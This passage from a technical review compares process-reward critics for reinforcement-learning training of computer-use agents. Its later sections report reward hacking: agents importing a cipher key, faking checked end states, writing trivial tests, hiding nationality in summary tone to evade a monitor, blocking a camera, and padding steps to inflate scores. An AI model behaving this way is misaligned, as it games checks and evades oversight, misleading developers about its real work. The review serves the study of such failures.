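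The adaptive-group critic produced the better agent even though its objections are less reliable. On CUAStepBench, with both critics running on Qwen3.6-27B, 30.6% of its objections are correct, compared with 44.0% of SeekJudge's. But the adaptive-group critic catches 57.2% of the errors, while SeekJudge catches 30.8%. Shang and colleagues don't state which model SeekJudge ran on in training. They tested it with three models, and 41% to 45% of its objections were correct and it caught 20% to 33% of errors, so with all three it was more reliable than the adaptive-group critic but missed more errors.

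This fits the arithmetic above. The trained agents succeeded in about a third of their runs, and at that rate a false alarm in a successful run weakens the reinforcement of a good step without reversing it. Training can therefore tolerate more false alarms in exchange for catching more errors. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, though, because the two critics also define a good step differently and use different scales. Which critic is better also depends on the measure, and the adaptive-group critic has the higher F1 score.

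Shang and colleagues examined 63 of the critic's disagreements with human labels and attributed 26 to missing knowledge of the application. In one case, the critic treated the password manager as the right place to change cookie settings. A consistent error like this could do lasting damage in training because the critic would reward the same wrong route every time.

### Other critics in the same formula

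Hao and colleagues' critic tracks the on-screen items that matter to a task as they appear and disappear. If the task is to delete a note, these might be the notes app, the note's title and the confirmation dialog. Each item has a value between 0 and 1, called its stain concentration. While the item is visible, the value equals the model's confidence that it has recognised the item. At each step after the item disappears, the value halves, or falls by a fifth for lasting items such as the open app.

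A step becomes a candidate key step when a value is high or changes. To check a candidate, the critic gathers screenshots from any point in the run where the same things were prominent. It confirms the candidate only if the step produced something new and relevant to the task. The final score weights the current concentrations at 40% and whether the step is a confirmed key step at 60%.

Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on tasks from AndroidWorld templates and tested it on other instances of the same templates. The last column shows how much higher the critic's average step score was in successful runs than in failed ones.

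| Reward | Success on AndroidWorld | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.3% | |
| Outcome only | 54.3% | |
| Outcome and GUI-Critic-R1 | 56.0% | 0.28 |
| Outcome and OS-Themis, 9B model | 58.6% | 0.14 |
| Outcome and OS-Themis, 27B model | 60.3% | 0.09 |
| Outcome and StainFlow, 9B model | 60.3% | 0.37 |
| Outcome and StainFlow, 27B model | 62.3% | 0.42 |

StainFlow beat the outcome reward by six to eight points, or seven to nine of the 116 tasks. GUI-Critic-R1, which lowered several agents' success in live trials, did not lower it here, though its two-task lead over the outcome reward could be noise.

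The score gap is a poor guide to the trained agent's success, although Hao and colleagues present a large gap as a sign of a good critic. With the larger model, OS-Themis had a smaller gap but produced a better agent. GUI-Critic-R1 had twice the gap of the smaller OS-Themis but produced a worse agent. This is probably because the outcome reward already separates successful runs from failed ones, and the critic contributes by distinguishing between steps of the same run, which the gap doesn't measure.

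With the 9B model, the agent completed a few fewer tasks each time part of StainFlow was removed. It completed 56.0% of tasks with the concentrations alone, 56.9% when the critic looked for key steps using only neighbouring screenshots, and 57.8% when the critic kept the concentrations but checked candidates against neighbouring screenshots only. Hao and colleagues also tried weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 for the process advantage, and 0.5 gave the best result.

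A critic for this formula can be much simpler. DM-PRM, from *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), asks an existing model one yes-or-no question about each step and adds the standardised answers to the advantage. It needs no step labels and no training of its own. The paper tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. On WebShop, adding DM-PRM to GRPO halved the number of iterations needed to reach GRPO's final success rate. On ALFWorld, agents reached the goal in fewer steps. But the average subtracted from the answers had to suit the environment, so the standardisation may need to change for a new one. Neither environment requires reading a screen, a major source of critics' errors on desktops.

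### Scores for the run or for each step

Wan and colleagues combine the signals in the reward, before GRPO computes any advantage. They also replace OSWorld's scripts. SeekJudge rates the whole run on several dimensions, such as how much of the task the agent completed and how strong the evidence of failure is. A small statistical model turns these ratings into a run score *S*<sup>run</sup>, and the reward adds twice the average step score:

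$$R_i = S_i^{\text{run}} + \frac{2}{N_i}\sum_{k=1}^{N_i} S_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

GRPO then gives every step of the run the same advantage. The step scores help to rank runs but don't distinguish between steps within a run.

Suppose SeekJudge counts filling the column and saving the file as completed subgoals, at +0.15 each. Including its scores for the stray click, the recovery and the repeated drag, the ten-step spreadsheet run totals 0.25, which adds 0.05 to the reward. A run without those three steps would gain about 0.09. The difference is tiny, but it can determine which runs training reinforces if all eight succeed and have nearly equal run scores.

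Wan and colleagues trained separate agents for Chrome, Impress and operating-system tasks and tested them on held-out tasks. Each figure is an average over the three areas and five training checkpoints.

| Reward | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 22.9% | 30.2% |
| CUAJudge, pass or fail | 24.5% | 25.1% |
| OS-Themis, pass or fail | 22.5% | 25.6% |
| SeekJudge, run score and average step score | 28.0% | 31.6% |

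On new tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge's rewards scored 3.3 points higher on average than agents trained with script rewards (standard error 1.15 points). On the training tasks, the scripts led by more than seven points with both agents. With only 12 to 24 training tasks per area, agents may have learned to satisfy particular scripts in ways that didn't transfer to new tasks. Averaging over checkpoints also favours a reward that works early, and the agents trained on scripts were still improving steadily.

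SeekJudge's reward still depended partly on OSWorld's scripts, because Wan and colleagues had fitted the small statistical model on about 1,000 runs that the scripts had labelled. In a check on Impress, UI-TARS reached 36.5% with a version of the model fitted on other data, compared with 38.8% with the usual version and 30.4% with the scripts.

The same agent and application show what each part of the reward contributes:

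| Reward | Success on held-back Impress tasks |
|---|---|
| Scripts, pass or fail | 30.4% |
| SeekJudge, pass or fail | 35.9% |
| SeekJudge, graded run score | 33.6% |
| Graded run score and average step score | 38.8% |
| The same, plus each step's own score | 40.3% |

Adding the average step score raised success by 5.2 points over the graded run score, but by only 2.9 points over a simple pass or fail from the same judge. Repeated training runs typically vary by two points, so a 2.9-point gap in one application is weak evidence.

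The version in the last row gives each step its own credit, as step-level critics are meant to allow. It has the best result here but had no overall advantage elsewhere. Compared with using the average alone, it lowered UI-TARS's score on operating-system tasks by 10 points and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's by 10.3. Both agents scored lower on Chrome tasks. Overall, UI-TARS scored 3.4 points lower and Qwen3-VL-8B scored about the same.

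One possible explanation for Shang and colleagues' gain from step credit is that their formula uses a different order of operations from Wan and colleagues' formula. Wan and colleagues add the run's reward to the step's score and then standardise the sum. The step scores therefore hardly matter when run scores differ widely, but dominate when run scores are about the same. In Shang and colleagues' formula, the process advantage always has half the spread of a standardised score. The critics also differ, and nobody has compared the two formulas with the same critic.

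### Milestones in successful and failed runs

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) use different rules to assign credit in successful and failed runs, so that training avoids rewarding detours in successful runs but still credits the useful parts of failed ones. Their method, ADMIRE, uses milestones, a short ordered list of checkpoints for each task.

GPT-4o writes the list from a successful run and revises it when the agent finds a better way to do the task. A small language model then compares the description of each action with the next milestone on the list. If they are similar enough, the step has reached the milestone and gets a score *m<sub>t</sub>* equal to the similarity, between 0.75 and 1. The milestone reward is

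$$
R_t^{\text{milestone}} =
\begin{cases}
m_t & \text{in a successful run} \\
\dfrac{k}{K} + 0.5\,m_t & \text{in a failed run}
\end{cases}
$$

where *m<sub>t</sub>* is zero for steps that reach no milestone, *K* is the number of milestones and *k* the number that the run reached. In a successful run, only milestone steps earn extra reward. In a failed run, every step receives credit for the run's overall progress, and milestone steps receive more.

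Training adds this reward to the outcome reward with a weight that starts at 0.3 and slowly shrinks, then standardises the total over all steps of all runs. Before standardisation, if a failed spreadsheet run reaches three of four milestones, each of its steps gets at least 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Every step of a successful run gets at least 1, so no failed run can score higher than a successful one at this weight.

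ADMIRE can't help with a task until the agent has completed it at least once, since the list comes from a successful run. After that, it provides a signal even when every new run fails, as long as some runs get further than others.

Zheng and colleagues compared ADMIRE against outcome rewards and against a GPT-4o critic that scores every step. The critic's scores also had a weight of 0.3. The agents hadn't trained on MobileMiniWob++, a set of short exercises with small web interfaces.

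| Agent and benchmark | No training | Outcome only | GPT-4o step scores | ADMIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, AndroidWorld | 18.1% | 26.7% | 27.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, MobileMiniWob++ | 52.1% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, AndroidWorld | 32.8% | 39.7% | 36.2% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MobileMiniWob++ | 57.6% | 51.1% | 58.8% | 61.1% |

ADMIRE scored highest in every row. With the GPT-4o critic, the larger agent scored 3.5 points lower on AndroidWorld than with outcome-only training, although the critic helped the same agent on MobileMiniWob++. Adding step scores from a capable general-purpose model therefore does not always improve an agent.

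Zheng and colleagues emphasise the hard AndroidWorld tasks, where the larger agent scored 19.0% with ADMIRE, 14.3% before training and 9.5% after outcome-only training. These rates are four, three and two tasks out of 21, which are too few to support a conclusion about long tasks.

The ablations support treating successful and failed runs differently. Removing the progress credit from failed runs lowered success the most, and adding it to successful runs also lowered success. Updating the milestones mattered less. The 7B agent averaged 52.6% over the two benchmarks with adaptive milestones and 52.2% with fixed ones written by people.

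The weight of the milestone reward could vary widely without much effect. On AndroidWorld, success rose from 39.7% with no milestone reward to 44.0% at a weight of 0.3, stayed high up to 0.75 and fell at 0.9. The drop may occur because, at 0.9, a milestone step in a failed run that got three quarters of the way earns up to 1.1, more than the 1.0 for an ordinary step in a successful run. The milestone reward can then compete with the reward for finishing the task.

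In Hao and colleagues' experiments, ADMIRE reached 56.9% with the 9B model and 57.8% with the 27B model, about three points above outcome-only training. But their version gave milestone steps a 1 and all other steps a 0, and left out ADMIRE's separate rules for successes and failures.

### Step scores instead of the outcome reward

*GUI-Shepherd* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison for all these combinations because it uses a critic in place of the outcome reward. The critic was trained on 52,000 phone actions, half good and half bad, with verdicts from human annotators and explanations from GPT-4o. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step was the critic's verdict plus a small term for correct formatting. The agent was trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO that trains a value function alongside the agent. The value function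 started from the critic's weights.

On AndroidWorld, UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 32.8% of tasks before training, 37.0% after PPO with the outcome reward and 40.5% after PPO with the critic. The critic-trained agent completed four more tasks than the one trained on the outcome reward. Because PPO adds up future rewards, an agent could collect more reward from the critic by taking more steps, but a limit of 15 steps per run left little room for that. No version was trained with both rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the outcome reward to the critic would have helped.

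Chen and colleagues also tested how the quality of the labels affects the critic and the agent. They trained three critics on labels of different quality and used each one to choose among three candidate actions at every step, without training the agent:

| Source of the labels | Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the critic | Success on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 86% | 86.3% | 33.6% |
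| GPT-4o, improved prompt | 92% | 89.7% | 34.4% |
| Human annotators | 98% | 94.9% | 36.2% |

This is one of the few experiments to vary a critic's accuracy while keeping its design fixed, and more accurate critics led to more finished tasks. The evidence is weak because the three success rates correspond to 39, 40 and 42 finished tasks. The result is also for best-of-N and may not carry over to training.

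A separate test shows that training on an imperfect critic's verdicts can work almost as well as training on exact rewards. The test used recorded phone tasks, where the correct action is known. The agent initially chose the right type of action 77.5% of the time. Training on exact rewards raised this to 79.6% after 200 updates, while training on the critic's verdicts raised it to 79.3% after 375 updates.

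### Checking the critic with further runs

The experiments so far use the critic's score directly in the reward. A critic can instead flag steps for closer examination, and new runs started from those steps test whether it was right.

*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) starts from failed runs. A stronger model suggests alternative actions at each step, and a critic looks for steps where the agent's own action scores low and an alternative scores high. The agent then continues from the alternative, and if it now completes the task, the step counts as critical. The agent learns from these pairs of actions through Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the better action more likely relative to the worse one.

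When the critic flags a correct step, the system tests it with a few extra runs, but the agent learns nothing wrong unless one of those runs succeeds by luck. If only a third of the flagged steps are real errors, the system needs about three tests for each error the agent learns from. Missed errors are a bigger problem, because the system only tests steps that the critic flags.

ProVer, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has a judge pick a potentially decisive segment of a run and uses additional runs to estimate the segment's advantage. The experiments covered two small text-based models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters, each trained in three environments. ProVer beat standard GRPO in all six comparisons, by 5% to 22% in relative terms. GRPO had the same number of extra runs, so the improvement must come from where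 ProVer uses them.

The paper also compared ProVer with CriticSearch, which turns a critic's verdicts on single actions directly into credit. Both methods used the same language model as the judge. ProVer did better in five of six comparisons, which suggests that verification helps beyond the judge's verdicts alone.

Neither paper shows whether this is practical on a desktop. A virtual machine can be restored to an earlier state, but that doesn't undo changes to a live website or recall an email the agent has already sent. Selecting which steps to test does keep the number of runs manageable. Testing two actions at one suspected step, with four continuations each, takes eight runs, compared with 80 in the theory section's example of testing every step. *PRO-CUA* doesn't need to restore earlier states because its critic grades actions that the computer never carries out, but it has no real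 outcome to check those grades against.

### Outcome rewards without a critic, and the cost of adding one

Large agents have improved on outcome rewards alone. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes a model with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active at a time. During reinforcement learning, a program inspects the computer's final state and returns a reward between 0 and 1, and the model learns from GRPO-style comparisons between runs. After an early dip, the average training score rose from about 0.49 to 0.64. Fractional rewards can also distinguish a nearly finished run from one that made little progress, which gives training some signal on tasks that the agent never completes.

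An earlier system, *EvoCUA* (2026), reached 56.7% on OSWorld, the best result for an open-weight model at the time. It learned mostly from tasks that its developers generated along with a way to verify each result. In a preliminary experiment with online reinforcement learning, rewards rose steadily.

Neither system was compared with a version trained with a critic, so a critic might have helped them too. But all the desktop and phone experiments with critics in this section trained agents of 3 to 8 billion parameters, often with a much larger model as the critic. Part of the benefit may come from the larger model's knowledge of the software, and a strong agent would have less to learn from it.

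The critic also takes time and computing power. In Shang and colleagues' method, a run with four groups needs at least 14 calls to a 27-billion-parameter model: one to form the groups, three for each group and one for the revision. When the system waited for these calls before starting the next run, it collected 60 runs an hour instead of 92. Scoring finished runs in the background raised this to 88, but the critic still needs its own hardware. Wan and colleagues start judging while the agent is still working, which cut waiting time and other overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction.

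Training with ADMIRE took 12.7% longer than training with outcome rewards, while training with the GPT-4o critic in the same study took 132.8% longer. Zheng and colleagues chose the small language model over GPT-4o to match milestones because it took 11 seconds instead of 780, although it was slightly less accurate (81.3% against 85.4% on 500 examples). DM-PRM depends on an outside service, which adds a fee and a delay to every iteration.

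The extra time and hardware that critics need make the reported gains hard to interpret. Outcome-only training could have completed more than two rounds in the time that one round with the GPT-4o critic took. None of the desktop and phone experiments gave the outcome-only agent the extra time or hardware that the critic used. ProVer's comparison comes closest, but it matches only the number of runs and doesn't count the time or hardware used by the judge.

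## Evidence on agents that exploit the critic or the task score

An agent can collect more reward in training without getting better at its tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. This complicates comparisons of critics, because a benchmark score can rise when an agent learns to exploit the scoring script and fall when a critic prevents it from doing so.

### Two kinds of shortcut

An outcome reward credits any route to a final state that the script accepts. Suppose the script for the spreadsheet task checks only that every row has the right number. An agent could delete all rows but two, type "No. 1" and "No. 2", save the file and pass. A process reward credits steps that the critic rates highly. If the critic gives every careful-looking action a high score, an agent could earn reward by highlighting cells and opening menus until it runs out of steps. A competent critic would give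 deleting the rows a low score, and the script would fail the agent that never filled the column.

*Tmax* (2026) trains agents that work through typed commands. A light check for reward hacking after reinforcement learning found two clear cases. In one, the agent was supposed to find a cipher's key by attacking the cipher, but it imported the key from the program's internal data. In its written reasoning, the agent called this cheating, then argued that the instructions didn't forbid it. In the other, the agent couldn't process a set of financial documents, so it created by hand the final state that it expected the evaluation to check. Both attempts scored zero, so neither raised the benchmark result.

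### MONA: approval without later reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewards a step for what the agent earns afterwards. This teaches an agent to plan, but it can also teach it to prepare a cheat several steps ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, removed the second effect by cutting the link between a step and later rewards. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An overseer estimates how useful each step will be for the rest of the task, and the agent learns to maximise only

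$$r^{I}(s_t, a_t) + r^{A}(s_t, a_t)$$

where *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward for action *a<sub>t</sub>* in state *s<sub>t</sub>* and *r<sup>A</sup>* is the overseer's approval. Ordinary training would add the expected rewards of all later steps. With MONA, the agent can still learn steps that pay off much later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed.

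After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its solution returned the input unchanged. Training had reinforced the easy tests because they made the next step easy. With MONA, the code's reward did not reinforce easy tests. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Each step was rewarded in the same way in both conditions, so the difference came from whether the code's reward was also credited to the earlier step of writing tests.

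In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the highest possible average reward without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

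The ordinarily trained agent scored above 0.4 while almost never triggering the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. Its summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 praised a low debt-to-income ratio, while its summary for an otherwise identical English teacher warned of very little disposable income. Changing only the nationality on applications sharply lowered this agent's score but made no difference to the MONA agent's score of about 0.4.

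In the third experiment, an agent had to push one box into a hole on a small grid, and a camera ended the run once it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then collected the reward twice. An agent trained with MONA did not do this. In another version, training started from an agent that already blocked the camera every time, and after training with MONA it stopped doing so.

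### When a lower score is the intended result

In the loan experiment, a score above 0.4 was evidence of cheating, so the better-behaved agent had to score lower. A benchmark score can also fall when an agent stops cheating. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating. A critic that gives no credit for the cheating steps might produce an agent that passes 50 tasks, all properly. The score would drop by ten points, although the number of tasks completed properly would rise from 45 to 50.

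The second agent may also be preferable because reinforcing a cheat on some tasks could lead to misbehavior well beyond them. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom) describes a 2025 result from Anthropic in which language models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during training went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

But a lower score could mean that the critic removed cheating or that it made the agent worse. Farquhar and colleagues could tell which had happened because they had separate tests and could change the nationality on an application. Researchers who report a lower OSWorld score would need a similar check, such as a human review of the passing runs. Without one, lost ability is the more likely explanation, because Cui and colleagues found no undeserved passes when they reviewed their agents' successful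 runs. That could change if an agent trains for a long time against the same scripts.

### What MONA costs

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA agents, almost by definition, to earn less reward than ordinary agents. As an example of what an agent might lose, they cite "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer who didn't understand the move would not have approved it.

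The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a MONA agent behaves optimally if the approval equals the reward a perfect agent could still expect. If the approval reflects what a human expert could still achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert. A computer-use critic that misses more than half of all errors is far from meeting either condition. In the grid experiment, when approval was noisier, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do the task well, which brought it closer to the point where it would learn to block the camera.

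*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the central result of the grid experiment and then tested approval from trained classifiers, which is closer to how a real critic works. The agents never blocked the camera, but they became much worse at the task. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that struggles to push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the more complicated trick with two boxes. The runs were also short pilots of at most 3,072 training steps.

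MONA doesn't prevent cheats that take a single step. In the programming experiment, an agent could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such cheats are often easier to detect, provided developers keep each step small enough to evaluate. They concede that an agent may follow a harmful plan for reasons other than its reward. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended improving monitoring first.

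Another objection is that developers who can see a multi-step cheat can correct the reward and keep ordinary training, while those who can't see it have little visible reason to accept a weaker agent. The loan experiment partly answers this, because its monitor saw all of the agent's text and still missed the cheat. However, the researchers had designed that task to reward cheating. In a fourth experiment, agents bidding in auctions never settled on the expected collusion under ordinary training, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

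The most important result for computer-use critics is that MONA loses much of its protection when approval depends on what happens later. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model finished the task after each summary, and the researchers used the result as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the fixed model, and the cheating returned.

This conflicts with the case for hindsight critics and progress rewards, which both use later outcomes to set the step reward. *PRO-CUA* is closer to MONA because its critic never sees what an action leads to. However, the published comparisons for *PRO-CUA* measure task success and weren't designed to detect cheating.

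### Inflated step scores in mathematics

The clearest evidence that models exploit step rewards comes from mathematics. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* reports results for a small language model that solved 24.9% of test problems before training. Training with a reward for correct answers alone raised its accuracy to 30.6%. Training with that reward plus a critic's score for every step lowered its accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and further training reduced it further.

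The model had learned to write many short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. One solution included lines such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the critic scored at 0.98 and 0.97. Later lines were nonsense and scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but each one still added to the total, which reached about 146, while a correct answer was worth 5.

Standardising the step scores delayed the problem without solving it. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. Two other remedies worked better:

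- **Clipping** subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a step scored 0.97 earns nothing and one scored 0.2 costs 0.7, so padding can't raise the total.
- **Taking differences** between neighbouring scores, as described in the theory section, leaves only the first step's score in the total.

Together, the remedies raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than a percentage point above the accuracy from rewarding correct answers alone. They stopped the damage, but the critic added little for this model. In a test on artificial solutions, subtracting a fixed penalty per step or dividing by length could still favour repetition.

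Cheng and colleagues showed that a model can exploit even an accurate critic. Their critic had the best average score reported on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first mistake in a solution. When training used the sum of the critic's scores, the model still collapsed after 25 training steps. By step 80, its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

In one example, the critic gave high scores to the opening steps, which planned the solution, and negative scores to the incorrect steps that followed. These scores were reasonable, but training on their sum made planning more likely and solving less likely, so the model learned to discuss problems without attempting them.

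PURE counts only the lowest step score, as the theory section described. Training with it stayed stable for more than 200 training steps and reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many steps as training on verified answers. The table shows results for the best saved version of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under each reward. The last column leaves out AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems.

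| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Verified answers for all problems | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| Lowest step score only | 48.3% | 45.4% |
| Lowest step score, plus verified answers for 10% of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

The paper gives 49.3% for the third reward, but the five scores it lists average 48.3%. Most of the combination's five-point lead comes from solving nine more AMC23 problems. With two other base models, the combination led by two to three points.

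Using the lowest step score delayed reward hacking but didn't end it. Around training step 270, the critic's scores rose while the share of correct answers dropped sharply. The model had begun to give replies that were empty or said only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday". The critic's score for a step doesn't depend on whether more steps follow, so these replies scored high. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step scores alone.

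Subtracting the average score per step from each step took more away from solutions with more steps. The model learned to do the opposite of padding and put everything into one enormous step, which left the critic with no separate steps to judge.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found a similar pattern with two existing kinds of step reward for language-model reasoning. The reward climbed quickly, the text became repetitive and accuracy fell. A third method, which ties each step's reward to the final outcome, remained stable.

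These results may not transfer to desktops. A language model can write extra lines almost freely, while a computer-use agent has a limited number of actions, and each one can change the screen. A tight step limit leaves little room for unnecessary actions, but an agent could still learn actions that merely look productive.

### Critic scores and task success in computer use

Evidence from computer use is thin. The most direct comes from Wan and colleagues, who gave every training run of Qwen3-VL-8B two verdicts, one from the judge that supplied the reward and one from OSWorld's script. If an agent learns to please the judge without doing the task, the judge's pass rate should rise faster than the script's. These are the changes over 75 training steps, in percentage points, averaged over Chrome, Impress and operating-system tasks:

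| Source of the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the scripts' pass rate | Judge minus scripts, start | Judge minus scripts, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld's scripts | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge diverged most from the scripts. It began stricter than they were and ended far more lenient, and only about a sixth of the apparent improvement showed up in the script scores. The Qwen agent trained with CUAJudge also did about five points worse on new tasks than the one trained with scripts.

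However, a judge that is hard to exploit doesn't necessarily train a good agent. OS-Themis stayed stricter than the scripts throughout and diverged by only 2.9 points, but the agent trained with it did hardly any better on new tasks than CUAJudge's.

The scripts make mistakes too. In a separate check of about 1,000 runs, another AI judge disagreed with the scripts on 71, and a person who didn't know which verdict came from the judge sided with it on 48, or about 5% of all the runs. Script errors at that rate could explain SeekJudge's 4.2-point divergence if the agent had moved towards valid work that the scripts reject, but they are much too rare to explain CUAJudge's 25-point divergence.

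This experiment provides little evidence about step-level critics in particular. Only SeekJudge's reward included step scores, and the comparison tracks its pass rate for whole runs, so it can't show whether the agent inflated the step scores. Training also lasted only 75 steps, which may be too few for an agent to find a critic's weak points. PURE's late failure appeared only after 270 training steps, although steps in the two settings aren't equivalent.

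Critics that judge from images can have a related problem in robotics. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut using only rewards from a general-purpose vision-language model. The model often labeled the task complete too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

### Outcome rewards as an anchor

The usual response to these failures is to keep an outcome reward alongside the critic, so that an agent can't earn a high reward just by taking steps that look good. PURE's results support this, since verified answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to keep training stable. Another approach is to make the step reward conditional on success. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one such method for code generation, Posterior-GRPO, in which the process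 reward depends on how the code executes.

A reward for correct answers must be strong enough to keep a model from exploiting the critic. The model that wrote padding worth 146 points was also rewarded for correct answers, and PURE's summed version collapsed at step 25 both with and without verified answers.

One objection to this is that an outcome reward brings back the incentive to game the checker. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* gives an example of a reward for a calculus problem whose answer is 117. A solution with that answer gets the full reward of 1, regardless of its steps. The near miss 118 gets 0.6, and any other answer gets the critic's score. Penalties of 0.3 for going in circles and 0.5 for omitting the final answer box discourage padding. But a model that guesses or copies 117 gets as much reward as one that derives it, and a model that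 always writes 118 can get 0.6 without doing any calculus.

The formula that Hao and colleagues and Shang and colleagues use has the same weakness. Suppose one attempt in four passes, and it passes by cheating. Even if the critic correctly gives the cheating step a zero, the step's total advantage is still +0.73 with the numbers in the previous section, so training reinforces it. The outcome term offsets the critic's low scores both when they are wrong about a good step and when they are right about a cheating one. Making the step reward conditional on success doesn't help, because an attempt that passes by cheating meets the condition.

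A checker can also approve solutions that harm training, even when the model isn't deliberately cheating. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, and the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted. Training collapsed within five steps. Marking solutions as wrong when a detector flagged repetition barely helped, because the model produced forms of repetition that the detector missed.

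How much an outcome reward helps therefore depends on how easily the agent can influence the check. In the MONA programming experiment, the agent wrote its own tests, and passing the outcome reward back to that step taught it to write useless ones. An OSWorld script that inspects a saved file is harder to influence, and the few audits of passing runs give no sign that agents often fool it. For tasks like these, dropping the outcome reward would prevent a kind of cheating that seems rare so far, but it would also remove a useful check on the critic. The case for rewarding only the critic's approval is stronger when the agent produces the evidence for its own success, such as a report that a judge reads.
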